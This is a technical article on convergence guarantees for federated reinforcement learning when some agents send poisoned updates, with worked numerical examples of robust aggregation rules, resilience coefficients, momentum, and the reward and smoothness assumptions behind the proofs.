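# Convergence guarantees for federated reinforcement learning under poisoning attacks

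## What is federated reinforcement learning, and what does a convergence guarantee under attack say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions in an environment and collecting rewards. In federated reinforcement learning, many agents do this, each in its own copy of the environment. They send summaries of what they have learned to a central server, which combines them into one shared policy without seeing any agent's raw experience. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the example of a hospital that has too few admission records to learn a good treatment policy alone and may not share those records.

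The server cannot check a summary against the experience behind it, so a faulty or attacker-controlled agent can spoil the policy for everyone. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that limits how far the trained policy can be from a stated target after a given amount of experience, under certain assumptions. Under attack, that limit must hold no matter what the attacker's agents send. Fan and colleagues present their algorithm, FedPG-BR, as the first in federated reinforcement learning with such a guarantee.

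### The learning problem

Theorists model the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution for the first state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, and the expected return J is the average return over all trajectories the policy could produce. If no reward exceeds 1, J cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, so J is a function of θ, written J(θ).

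Policy gradient methods increase J(θ) by repeatedly taking small steps along its gradient ∇J(θ), the direction of steepest increase. An agent does not know P, so it cannot compute this gradient exactly, but it can estimate the gradient from trajectories. The estimate requires only the rewards and the score function, which is the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to θ.

A simple example has one state, one step and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is therefore p, and its true gradient is p(1−p). The score function is 1−p for action A and −p for action B. At θ = 0 the policy picks each action half the time. Multiplying the score by the reward gives an estimate of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a trajectory with A and −0.5 × 0 = 0 for one with B. Their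 average is 0.25, which equals the true gradient, although neither trajectory gives that value alone. A step of size 1 along the gradient moves θ to 0.25 and raises p from 0.50 to about 0.56. On longer trajectories, the common GPOMDP estimator multiplies each discounted reward by the sum of the score functions of the actions up to that point, so an action gets no credit for earlier rewards.

Other methods learn values and derive the policy from them. The optimal value function Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning starts with a guess at Q* and repeatedly replaces it with an estimate of that sum, computed from samples and the current guess. Suppose the choice between A and B repeats forever with γ = 0.9.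 Always choosing A gives a discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so Q* is 10 for A and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B. Starting from a guess of zero for both, exact updates reduce the largest error from 10 to 9 to 8.1, multiplying it by γ each time.

### One round of training

In each round, the server sends the current policy parameters θ to the agents. Each agent samples a batch of B trajectories with that policy, averages the B gradient estimates into one update gᵢ, and sends gᵢ back. The server then sets θ ← θ + η·A(g₁, …, g_N), where η is the step size, N is the number of agents and A is the aggregation rule. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) describe the round this way in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, with the plain average as the simplest choice of A.

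Averaging estimates across agents reduces the number of samples each agent needs. In the two-action problem at θ = 0, an estimate from one trajectory has a standard deviation of 0.25. An agent with 100 trajectories can reduce this to 0.025, and ten such agents together can reduce it to about 0.008. One agent alone would need 1,000 trajectories to reach the same accuracy. This is called linear speedup, which means that N agents each need about 1/N as many samples as one agent working alone.

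When the agents learn values, the server broadcasts its current estimate of Q* as a table. In the algorithm from *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), each agent keeps this table fixed for a whole round. For every state-action pair, the agent averages the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The server then aggregates the agents' averages entry by entry.

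Both versions rely on the server to follow the protocol. In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan and Fan (2024) call the server a single point of failure and replace it with an agreement protocol among the agents.

### Poisoning and the Byzantine model

An attacker who controls some of the agents can corrupt training through data poisoning or model poisoning. Data poisoning falsifies the experience from which an agent computes its update. In model poisoning, the attacker crafts the update directly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attackers using model poisoning in federated learning generally, either to prevent convergence or to achieve a chosen effect without detection. Fan and colleagues tested both kinds of poisoning with ten agents, three of them malicious. In their random-action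 attack, the malicious agents ignore the server's policy, act at random and compute their gradients from the resulting trajectories. In their sign-flipping attack, they compute the correct gradient but send it multiplied by −2.5.

Most proofs cover both kinds of poisoning by allowing f of the N agents, a fraction α = f/N below one half, to be Byzantine. A Byzantine agent may send the server any vector, collude with the other Byzantine agents, and know everything about the system. The remaining, honest agents follow the algorithm and report what they computed. Data poisoning fits this model because an agent that trains on false data still sends a vector, and a Byzantine agent may send any vector. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the reduction trivial for that reason.

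It is harder to show the converse, that data poisoning can do as much harm as a gradient attack. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can turn any converging gradient attack into an equally harmful data poisoning attack. The theorem covers personalized federated learning, in which each user keeps their own model, and it requires convex losses. Expected return is not concave in the policy's parameters, so the result does not transfer to reinforcement learning, where an attacker limited to false experience may be weaker than the Byzantine model assumes. Such an attacker can still do serious harm. In experiments by Fan and colleagues on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, federated versions of two older methods learned nothing when three of the ten agents took random actions.

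The Byzantine model covers data poisoning only when the attacker acts through agents it controls. If the attacker instead tampers with the reward signal that every agent receives, all N agents report honestly about a falsified environment. The number of attacker-controlled agents is then f = 0, and the theorem guarantees convergence to the solution of the wrong problem. Fang and colleagues exclude attacks on environments and rewards from their threat model because they consider such attacks often impractical.

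The plain average has no defence against Byzantine agents. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker can make the average of N updates equal any vector U by sending N·U minus the sum of the other updates. If nine honest agents in the two-action problem each send 0.25 and the attacker aims for an average of −1, it sends −10 − 2.25 = −12.25, and the server takes a full step towards the worthless action. The same attack works against any fixed weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero.

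A server would easily spot −12.25 among values near 0.25, but several attackers can reverse the update with less conspicuous values. If seven honest agents send the gradient g and three attackers send −2.5g, the average is (7 − 7.5)g/10 = −0.05g, a small step in the wrong direction. Provable defences therefore replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which bounds the effect of a minority of arbitrary inputs.

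### Three meanings of "converges"

Theorems in this field use the word for three different outcomes.

The weakest guarantee is convergence to an ε-stationary point, meaning parameters θ at which E‖∇J(θ)‖² is at most ε², so the gradient is nearly zero. (Fan and colleagues write ε where this definition has ε², so their single-agent sample count of order 1/ε^(5/3) becomes 1/ε^(10/3) here.) Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, note that policy gradient algorithms are widely understood to reach only a stationary point, even on simple control problems. Such a point may be a local maximum or a saddle point (*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, 2020).

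A policy can have a nearly zero gradient and still be very poor. In the two-action problem, if θ is about −6.9, the policy chooses the rewarded action once in a thousand times. The gradient p(1−p) is then just under 0.001, so the policy is ε-stationary for ε = 0.001, but its expected return is only 0.001 out of a possible 1. This can also happen without unusual parameters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. In a simplified version, the agent needs 20 correct choices in a row, a wrong choice ends the episode, and the initial policy chooses correctly with probability 1/2 in every state. The expected return is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the gradient has a norm of about two in a million. The untrained policy is already ε-stationary for ε = 0.00001, so a theorem that guarantees only an ε-stationary point could be satisfied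 before the first round of training.

A small optimality gap is a much stronger outcome. The gap is J* − J(θ), the expected return of the best policy minus that of the learned one, and it is close to 1 in both examples above. Bounding it requires extra structure in the problem, usually gradient domination, which means that the gap is at most a constant times a measure of the gradient's size, so no bad stationary points exist. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses assumptions of this kind to prove a bound on the gap under Byzantine attack.

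For value-based methods, convergence means that the estimate of Q* has a small error, measured at the state-action pair where the estimate is worst. If the error is small enough, the resulting policy is optimal. In the repeated version of the two-action problem, the true values are 10 and 9, so any estimate with an error below 0.5 ranks the actions correctly.

### The form of a bound

The theorems differ in what they bound, but the right-hand sides resemble one another:

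error ≤ optimisation term + sampling term + corruption term

The optimisation term reflects the distance from the starting point and shrinks over the rounds. The sampling term comes from the randomness of honest data and shrinks as the number of agents and the data each collects increase. The corruption term comes only from the attackers and is zero when α = 0. The table gives the three terms for three results, omitting constants, logarithms and powers of 1/(1−γ). T is the number of rounds, B the number of trajectories per agent per round, σ a bound on the error of a single-trajectory gradient estimate, M the total number of samples per agent, and m the share of time an agent spends at its least visited state-action pair. The resilience coefficient λ measures how much error an aggregation rule lets through; for the best rules, it is roughly proportional to α when α is small.

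| Result | Bounded quantity | Optimisation | Sampling | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | E‖∇J‖² | 1/(T·B^(1/3)) | σ²/(N·B) | α²σ²/B |
| Ganesh and colleagues | J* − J(θ) | 1/T | 1/√(N·T) | λ/√T |
| Maity and Mitra | largest error in Q* | 1/(N·M) | 1/√(m·N·M) | α/√(m·M) |

In the bound of Fan and colleagues, the corruption term does not contain T, so longer training does not reduce it, but larger batches do. In the bound of Maity and Mitra, the term fades as each honest agent gathers more data. In both, more data per update brings the honest updates closer together, so a false update must be closer to the truth to pass as honest. The result of Ganesh and colleagues also includes a separate fixed error, √ε_bias/(1−γ), which measures how well the chosen class of policies can represent a good one. This error is present even without an attacker.

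None of the three corruption terms shrinks when more agents join and the attacker fraction stays the same. In every row, the sampling term equals the corruption term at N = 1/α², ignoring constants and logarithms and taking λ as proportional to α. If one agent in ten is an attacker, this is 100 agents. Beyond that number, adding agents at the same attacker fraction hardly improves the guarantee.

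All three results also assume that the agents face the same decision process. If the environments differ, honest updates differ even with unlimited data, and attackers can hide poisoned updates among those differences. Farhadkhani and colleagues reach a related conclusion about personalized learning, that any robust algorithm is more vulnerable when honest users' data is more heterogeneous.

### Why proofs from supervised learning do not carry over

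Byzantine-robust training was well developed in supervised learning before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues give several reasons why one cannot simply reuse its proofs. One is that the objective is not concave, though theorems about stationary points do not require concavity. Two other reasons are more serious.

Reinforcement learning agents collect their data with the current policy, so a successful attack in one round changes what the honest agents see in the next, unlike in supervised learning, where the data stay fixed as the model changes. Suppose attackers push the two-action policy until it chooses the rewarded action with probability p = 0.001, and then stop. An honest agent that samples 100 trajectories has about a 90 per cent chance of never choosing that action, in which case its gradient estimate is exactly zero. About nine in ten honest agents therefore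 report zero, and a rule that follows the majority leaves the policy unchanged.

The moving distribution also complicates methods that reuse old gradients to reduce noise, because they have to weight each trajectory by its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one. If p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, a trajectory with action A carries a weight of 50. Fan and colleagues assume that the variance of these weights is bounded. Ganesh and colleagues object that nobody can verify this in practice, and they use second derivatives instead of the weights.

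The other obstacle is noise. Early robust-aggregation proofs require honest agents' gradient estimates to vary little relative to the true gradient. For Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours, Blanchard and colleagues require the standard deviation times a factor η(N, f) to be less than the gradient's norm. With ten agents and three attackers, that factor is √83, or about 9.1. In the two-action problem at p = 0.5, an agent must therefore average more than 83 trajectories per round to meet the condition. At p = 0.001, it needs about 83,000 because the gradient is much smaller relative to the noise.

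## How do robust aggregation rules limit what attackers can do?

The server knows how many agents there are and assumes a limit f on the number of attackers, but it does not know which agents they are. A robust aggregation rule must turn N vectors, up to f of them arbitrary, into one vector close to the average of the honest ones. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such rules, list ten that researchers currently use. Five are enough to show how they work:

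- The coordinate-wise median treats each coordinate separately and returns the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values when N is even.
- The trimmed mean also treats each coordinate separately. It drops the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the remaining N − 2f.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all N updates. For single numbers it is the ordinary median.
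- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest total.
- Minimum-diameter averaging considers every group of N − f updates, picks the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it.

The first two rules take little computation, even for large neural networks. Minimum-diameter averaging has to search through all the groups, which number 120 for ten agents and three attackers but more than two trillion for 50 agents and 15 attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) also adjusts Krum to count one more neighbour. This version, Krum*, lets ten agents tolerate four attackers instead of three.

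### A worked example

Suppose seven honest agents send the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. Their mean is 1.0, which is the step the server should take. If three attackers each send −10, the plain average becomes −2.3, a large step in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean drops the three lowest values, which are the attackers', and the three highest, which are honest. The remaining values, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, average 0.825.

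The rule has removed every attacker's value, but its output is 0.175 too low because it also removed the three highest honest values. The attackers could have caused the same error without sending outliers. If they send 0.6, matching the lowest honest value, the trimmed mean is again 0.825, and nobody can tell from the ten numbers which of the four agents sending 0.6 is honest.

If the honest deviations from the mean are ten times larger, the honest values become −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and their mean is still 1.0. If the attackers again match the lowest honest value and send −3, the trimmed mean averages −3, −1, 0 and 1, which gives −0.75. The server then steps in the wrong direction, even though it uses a robust rule and seven of the ten agents are honest.

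| Rule | Attackers send −10 | Attackers send 0.6 | Tenfold spread, attackers send −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.3 | 0.88 | −0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.825 | 0.825 | −0.75 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Krum* | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.0 | 0.73 | −1.71 |

Krum* and minimum-diameter averaging recover the exact honest mean when the attackers send −10, but they do worse than the other rules when the attackers send values similar to the honest ones. The plain average comes closest to the honest mean in the last two columns. A robust rule limits the damage from the worst possible attack, but it can produce a larger error than plain averaging under a mild one.

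The errors in the last column are exactly ten times those in the column before it for every rule. Both columns have the same number of attackers, so the difference comes entirely from the spread among the honest agents.

### The resilience coefficient

Farhadkhani and colleagues turn this dependence on honest spread into a definition. A rule F is (f, λ)-resilient if, for any N vectors and any set S of N − f of them,

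‖F(g₁, …, g_N) − ḡ_S‖ ≤ λ · max ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖, with i and j in S,

where ḡ_S is the average over S. The inequality must hold for every such set because the rule cannot know which set is the honest one. For the honest set, it limits the distance between the output and the honest mean to λ times the largest distance between two honest updates. The definition involves only the rule, so one can check it without knowing anything about the learning problem. It also implies that if all honest agents send the same vector, the output is that vector, whatever the attackers do.

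For single numbers, the trimmed mean has coefficient λ = f/(N − f). To show this, let c be the output and D the spread of the honest values. At most f values come from attackers, so for each k up to N − 2f, the k-th lowest honest value is no higher than the k-th lowest value that survives trimming. The lowest N − 2f honest values therefore average at most c. The other f honest values are within D of the lowest honest value, which is itself at most c, so none exceeds c + D. The honest mean is then at most c + D·f/(N − f). The same argument from the other end shows that it is at least c − D·f/(N − f).

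With ten agents and three attackers, λ is 3/7. The honest spread in the first example is 0.8, so the error cannot exceed 0.34. The actual error was 0.175. If four honest agents send 0, three send 1 and the attackers send 0, the spread is 1 and the limit is 3/7. The error reaches that limit because the trimmed mean is 0 while the honest mean is 3/7. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(N − f), so the trimmed mean is the best possible rule for single numbers by this measure.

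The guarantee for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean is weaker for policies with many parameters, because attackers can push every coordinate a little. With N agents, f of them attackers, the coefficient λ in its proven error bound includes a factor of √d for d parameters, capped at 2√(N − f). For a large network trained by ten agents, three of them attackers, this gives λ ≈ 2.3. Minimum-diameter averaging has λ = 2f/(N − f) regardless of dimension, which is 6/7 in this example. Ganesh and colleagues apply the same definition of λ to federated policy gradients, where it determines the size of the corruption term.

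When f = 0, the trimmed mean and minimum-diameter averaging become the plain average, so their coefficients fall to zero, but those of the two medians and Krum* do not. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show that this can make training fail even when every agent is honest. One of their examples is a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, a difference that remains however much data is collected. They also trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with 16 honest agents, making each class half as common as the one before. Both medians and Krum learned only the two most common classes, which limited accuracy to about 75 per cent.

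Rare rewards produce the same kind of skew in reinforcement learning. In the two-action problem of the previous section, most honest agents report zero once the policy rarely chooses the rewarded action. If the server sets f = 3 for ten agents, the trimmed mean also returns zero unless at least four of them choose that action.

### Why no rule survives when half the agents are attackers

Every coefficient above requires f < N/2. Suppose five of ten agents are attackers, and the server receives five updates equal to M and five equal to −M. Either the agents sending M are honest and the correct output is M, or the agents sending −M are honest and the correct output is −M. The server receives identical messages in both cases, so it must produce the same output v. The distances from v to M and to −M add up to at least 2M, so the error is at least M in one of the cases. The honest spread is zero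 in both, and M can be as large as the attackers like, so no finite λ can work. If attackers are in the majority, the extra attackers can send zero in both cases, and the same argument applies.

Karimireddy and colleagues give essentially this proof, and Ganesh and colleagues rely on it when they call f < N/2 the optimal limit.

Running more rounds or storing more history does not help the server either. Suppose action A pays 1 and B pays 0 in the first world, and the rewards are swapped in the second. The attackers simulate the opposite world and run the honest algorithm on it, so their messages are as consistent over time as those of the honest agents. If training ends with a policy that chooses A with probability p, the optimality gap is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them.

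The argument fails if the server has its own information. Farhadkhani and colleagues point to methods that can withstand a majority of attackers because the server holds some verified data, though they doubt that this is practical.

Guarantees weaken well before half the agents are attackers. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer criterion, which requires the squared error to be at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. For the trimmed mean, the paper lists κ as about 0.84 when 10 per cent of agents are attackers, 7.9 at 30 per cent and 150 at 45 per cent.

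### Larger batches and pre-processing

The spread of honest updates determines how much damage attackers can do, so anything that reduces the spread limits the damage. The simplest way is for each agent to average more trajectories before sending an update. The spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so undoing the tenfold increase in the example requires 100 times as many trajectories. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves the corresponding result for statistical learning. If each agent has M samples, training with the trimmed mean gives an error of order α/√M + 1/√(N·M), ignoring logarithms. No method can achieve a better order, and only increasing M reduces both terms.

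The server can also reduce the spread of the updates after it receives them. González and colleagues include several such pre-processing steps in their library, mainly for agents whose data differ so much that a robust rule might discard honest updates as outliers. In bucketing, the server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging honest updates reduces their spread, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With ten agents in pairs, three attackers can corrupt three of the five averages, which is a majority. Wang and colleagues note that pairing therefore halves the tolerable attacker fraction, from one half to one quarter. Nearest-neighbour mixing instead averages each update with those closest to it. The condition they quote for this to improve robustness always requires an attacker fraction below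 one ninth.

Clipping limits the length of every update, but attackers can still bias the result. In centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, the server starts from the previous round's result, pulls in any update that is more than a set distance away, and then averages. An attacker's update still counts at the full length that clipping allows, and the server must base that length on the spread of honest updates to avoid distorting them. Wang and colleagues calculate that if one agent in five is an attacker and all attackers push in the same direction, the output is off by 0.58 standard deviations of the honest updates, provided that no honest update is more than three standard deviations from the mean. They propose ignoring distant updates altogether, which removes this error for obvious outliers but still allows bias from attackers who stay within the honest range.

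In a well-known attack called "A Little Is Enough", the attackers shift their updates away from the honest mean by an amount small enough to pass as noise. González and colleagues implement a version that tries many shift sizes and keeps the one that moves the server's output furthest from the honest mean.

### Why rules without memory keep a permanent error

A shift that looks like noise in one round becomes serious when attackers repeat it in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a server cannot prevent this if it treats each round separately. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result does not depend on which agent sent which update in each round, which includes all five rules above when agents send ordinary gradient estimates. The theorem concerns strongly convex losses, which are the easiest to minimise, and assumes that the noise in each estimate has constant variance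 σ². Even then, on some problems the final loss exceeds the minimum by order ασ²/μ, where μ is the curvature of the loss, however long training continues.

The proof again uses two worlds, here with α = 0.3, σ = 1 and μ = 1. The server is learning a parameter x. In the first world, all agents are honest, and each agent's gradient estimate is x − 4.47 with probability 0.05 and x otherwise. The average is x − 0.22, so the best parameter is 0.22. In the second world, every honest agent correctly reports x, so the best parameter is 0, but the attackers send x − 4.47 as often as that value would have appeared in the first world. If there are enough agents, then with probability at least one half there are enough attackers to do this in every round. The server then receives the same collection of numbers in both worlds, so in at least one of them its final parameter is at least 0.11 from the best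 value.

A similar problem can arise in reinforcement learning. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 in one try out of 20 and action B always gives 0.02, so A is better on average. In a second environment, A never gives a reward, so B is better, but attackers occasionally send the update that a successful try of A would have produced. With enough agents, a server without memory will receive the same mix of updates in both environments, so it cannot learn the right action in both.

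The reports in the two environments differ only in who sends them. If A really yields rewards, every agent occasionally reports a success, whereas false successes always come from the same attackers. After 1,000 trajectories under a policy that chooses each action half the time, an honest agent should have seen about 25 successes if the rewards are real and none if they are false.

Larger batches reduce the noise and therefore the permanent error in the theorem, but no fixed batch size removes that error. The same is true of the corruption term in Fan and colleagues' bound.

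### How momentum removes the error

The server does not need to keep records on every agent to make use of the past. Instead, each agent can send a running average of its gradient estimates, known as its momentum:

mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ

The server applies its robust rule to a running average of each agent's updates, weighted by a coefficient β between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 gives more weight to past updates. Averaging largely cancels out an honest agent's noise, which is independent from round to round, but it does not cancel out an attacker's persistent shift.

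Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, momentum multiplies the squared honest spread by (1 − β)/(1 + β). This factor is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99. With β = 0.99, the spread is therefore about 14 times smaller. In the tenfold-spread example, this would raise the trimmed mean from −0.75 to about 0.88 if the honest mean stayed the same, and the server would again step in the right direction. Without momentum, an agent would need a batch 199 times larger to achieve the same reduction.

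The disadvantage is that old gradients describe old policies. As β increases, honest agents agree more closely with one another, but their shared average lags further behind the true gradient. The theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues balances the two effects by setting β = √(1 − 24ηL), where η is the step size and L is the smoothness constant. If ηL is 0.001, for example, β is about 0.988. The step size is proportional to 1/√T for a run of T rounds, so longer runs use smaller steps and average over more of the past. The average squared gradient is then at most of order

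σ · √[(1/(N − f) + λ²(N − f)) / T]

The second term inside the brackets comes from the attackers and, unlike the permanent error above, shrinks as T grows. The result holds for any f below N/2 and requires only a smooth loss and unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance. But if the attacker fraction stays the same, λ²(N − f) grows with N, so the bound gets worse as more agents join. For policy gradients, Ganesh and colleagues use a sharper probability argument to replace the factor N − f with log N.

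Variance reduction deals with the lag more directly by having each agent adjust its running average whenever the policy changes, using an estimate of how much the gradient has changed. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with one such method, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for ordinary momentum. In Ganesh and colleagues' version, agents estimate the change in the gradient from second derivatives of the return.

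Experiments on image classification support the theory. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 25 agents, five of them attackers, under four kinds of attack. With momentum (β = 0.99), the resilient rules reached about the same accuracy as training without attackers. Without momentum, the "A Little Is Enough" attack substantially reduced their accuracy. On one of the datasets, a rule that is not (f, λ)-resilient performed equally badly with and without momentum.

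Momentum also works only if the attackers are the same agents throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group can be Byzantine in each round, an agent's history is no longer informative, and their lower bound applies to every algorithm. An attacker could create this situation by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so they suggest that the server register all participants before training.

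## What do the proofs assume about attackers, rewards, policies and updates?

Convergence proofs for federated policy gradients assume that attackers are a minority, rewards are bounded, the policy changes smoothly with its parameters, and honest agents' gradient estimates are not too noisy. Most of these assumptions introduce a constant, and the sizes of these constants determine whether a theorem applies to any realistic training run.

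### Who the attackers are

The theorems differ on whether the set of attackers may change from round to round. Fan and colleagues let an agent be Byzantine in some rounds and honest in others, as do Jordan and Fan. Ganesh and colleagues keep the set of honest agents fixed throughout training, which methods that use momentum require.

In round t of their algorithm, an agent's running gradient estimate gives the newest gradient a weight of 1/t and past gradients a weight of 1 − 1/t. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent in round 100, adds an error X to its stored estimate and leaves. Even if the agent follows the algorithm from then on, it still carries an error of X/2 in round 200 and X/10 in round 1,000. An attacker who controls three of ten agents at a time and switches to new ones after each round can corrupt all ten estimates in four rounds. In the other two algorithms, agents send the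 server fresh gradients and store nothing, so they recover as soon as the attacker leaves. However, rules without memory leave a permanent error.

All three theorems require attackers to be a minority in every round. Jordan and Fan also assume that attackers cannot change or delay honest agents' messages. An agent that sends nothing, or sends a message in the wrong format, counts as Byzantine, so agents silenced by a network outage count toward the same limit as attackers.

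Many robust rules also need f as an input, so the server has to guess it. In the earlier example, seven honest agents send values around 1 and three attackers send −10. If the server sets f = 2, the trimmed mean drops only two of the three false values and returns −0.93. Guessing too high does less harm. Ganesh and colleagues note that an upper bound on f is enough, although the guarantee then depends on that bound. Setting f = 4 in the example raises the trimmed mean's λ from 3/7 to 4/6. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not need f.

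### How long an honest update can be

The proofs assume that rewards lie in a fixed range, from 0 to R in Fan and colleagues' theorem and from −R to R in Ganesh and colleagues'. They also assume that, for every state, action and parameter vector, the score function has norm at most G and its derivative with respect to θ has norm at most M (which no longer stands for a number of samples).

Together with the reward limit, G determines how long an honest update can be. In the GPOMDP estimator, the discounted reward at step h is at most γʰR, and the sum of score functions that multiplies it has a length of at most (h + 1)G. For a trajectory of H steps, h + 1 is at most H, and the discount factors add up to at most 1/(1−γ). The estimate g therefore satisfies

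‖g‖ ≤ HGR/(1−γ)

Fan and colleagues' version also allows the estimator to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the reward, but here the baseline is zero. The bound for a single trajectory also holds for the update that an honest agent sends, because that update is an average over a batch of trajectories.

Keeping the factor h + 1 instead of replacing it with H can tighten this bound. The sum of (h + 1)γʰ over all steps is at most 1/(1−γ)², so ‖g‖ is also at most GR/(1−γ)², the form Ganesh and colleagues use. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, each step earns a reward of 1. With H = 500, γ = 0.99 and G = 1, the first bound is 50,000 and the second is 10,000.

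These limits apply only to honest updates. Even if the server rejected every update with a norm above 10,000, one attacker among ten agents could still move the plain average by 1,000.

### The smoothness constant and the step size

The same assumptions limit how sharply the expected return can curve. J(θ) is the sum over all trajectories of their probability times their return, and only the probability depends on θ. Differentiating the probability p(τ|θ) twice gives

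∇²p = p · (∇log p · ∇log pᵀ + ∇²log p)

The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇log p is a sum of H score functions and has a length of at most HG. The product of ∇log p with itself is then at most H²G², and ∇²log p is at most HM. Multiplying their sum by the largest possible return, R/(1−γ), gives the smoothness constant that Fan and colleagues use:

L = HR(M + HG²)/(1−γ)

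In the proofs, L limits the step size. If the server moves by η∇J, the return rises by at least η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J‖². This guaranteed gain is largest at η = 1/L and disappears at η = 2/L. Proofs for noisy gradients usually require smaller steps. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), for example, limits the step to at most 1/(2L) for the plain policy gradient method.

For pole balancing with H = 500, R = 1, γ = 0.99 and G = M = 1, L is 500 × 501 × 100, or about 2.5 × 10⁷, so a step of 1/L is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Fan and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻³ in their CartPole experiments, which is about 25,000 times larger. The comparison is inexact because they set γ = 0.999, which makes L ten times larger by this formula, and used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient.

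Much of the difference comes from a loose bound. Ganesh and colleagues use a smaller constant, which they credit to Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2022):

L = R(G² + M)/(1−γ)²

A reward at step h depends only on the actions up to that step, so only h + 1 score functions matter. The score function averages to zero at every step, whatever happened before, so the cross terms between steps have zero expectation. The mean squared length of the sum of these score functions is then at most (h + 1)G² instead of (h + 1)²G². With the same numbers, these two facts lower L to 20,000 and raise 1/L to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the published step size.

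Even this constant is a worst-case bound. In the two-action problem, the score function has norm at most 1 and its derivative is at most 1/4, so both formulas give L = 1.25. The true curvature of the return never exceeds 0.096, about one-thirteenth of that. Training can therefore work well with step sizes far above 1/L, but the theorem does not cover them.

In Ganesh and colleagues' method, the server moves the parameters a fixed distance in the direction of the aggregated update, whatever the update's length. That distance depends on G and on the constant in their Fisher non-degeneracy assumption, which requires the score functions to cover every direction in parameter space. It does not depend on L, which affects only the size of the final bound.

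### Which policies satisfy the assumptions

A tabular softmax policy has one parameter for each state and action, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The score function has an entry of 1 − π(a|s) for the chosen action a and −π(b|s) for every other action b in that state. Its length is at most √2 and its derivative is at most 1/2, even when the policy is almost deterministic. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a smaller bound on the average squared length, which is at most 1 − 1/|A| for |A| actions, or 1/2 for two actions.

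Whether a tabular policy has a bounded score depends on how the table stores the policy. If the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the score of an action with probability p is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) raises a similar objection to common smoothness conditions, which in its tabular setting exclude policies that are close to deterministic, although the optimal policy is often deterministic.

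Robots usually need continuous actions, which a Gaussian policy provides by adding random noise to a mean action. Suppose the action is a single number, the mean is θ·φ(s) for a feature vector φ(s) of length 1, and the noise has standard deviation ν. The score function is then

(a − θ·φ(s)) · φ(s)/ν²

An action z standard deviations from the mean has a score of length z/ν. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no finite G bounds this length. Ten agents that each run 48 trajectories of 500 steps take 240,000 actions in a round. One or two of these actions should be more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a score length above 45 when ν = 0.1. Longer training will produce larger scores.

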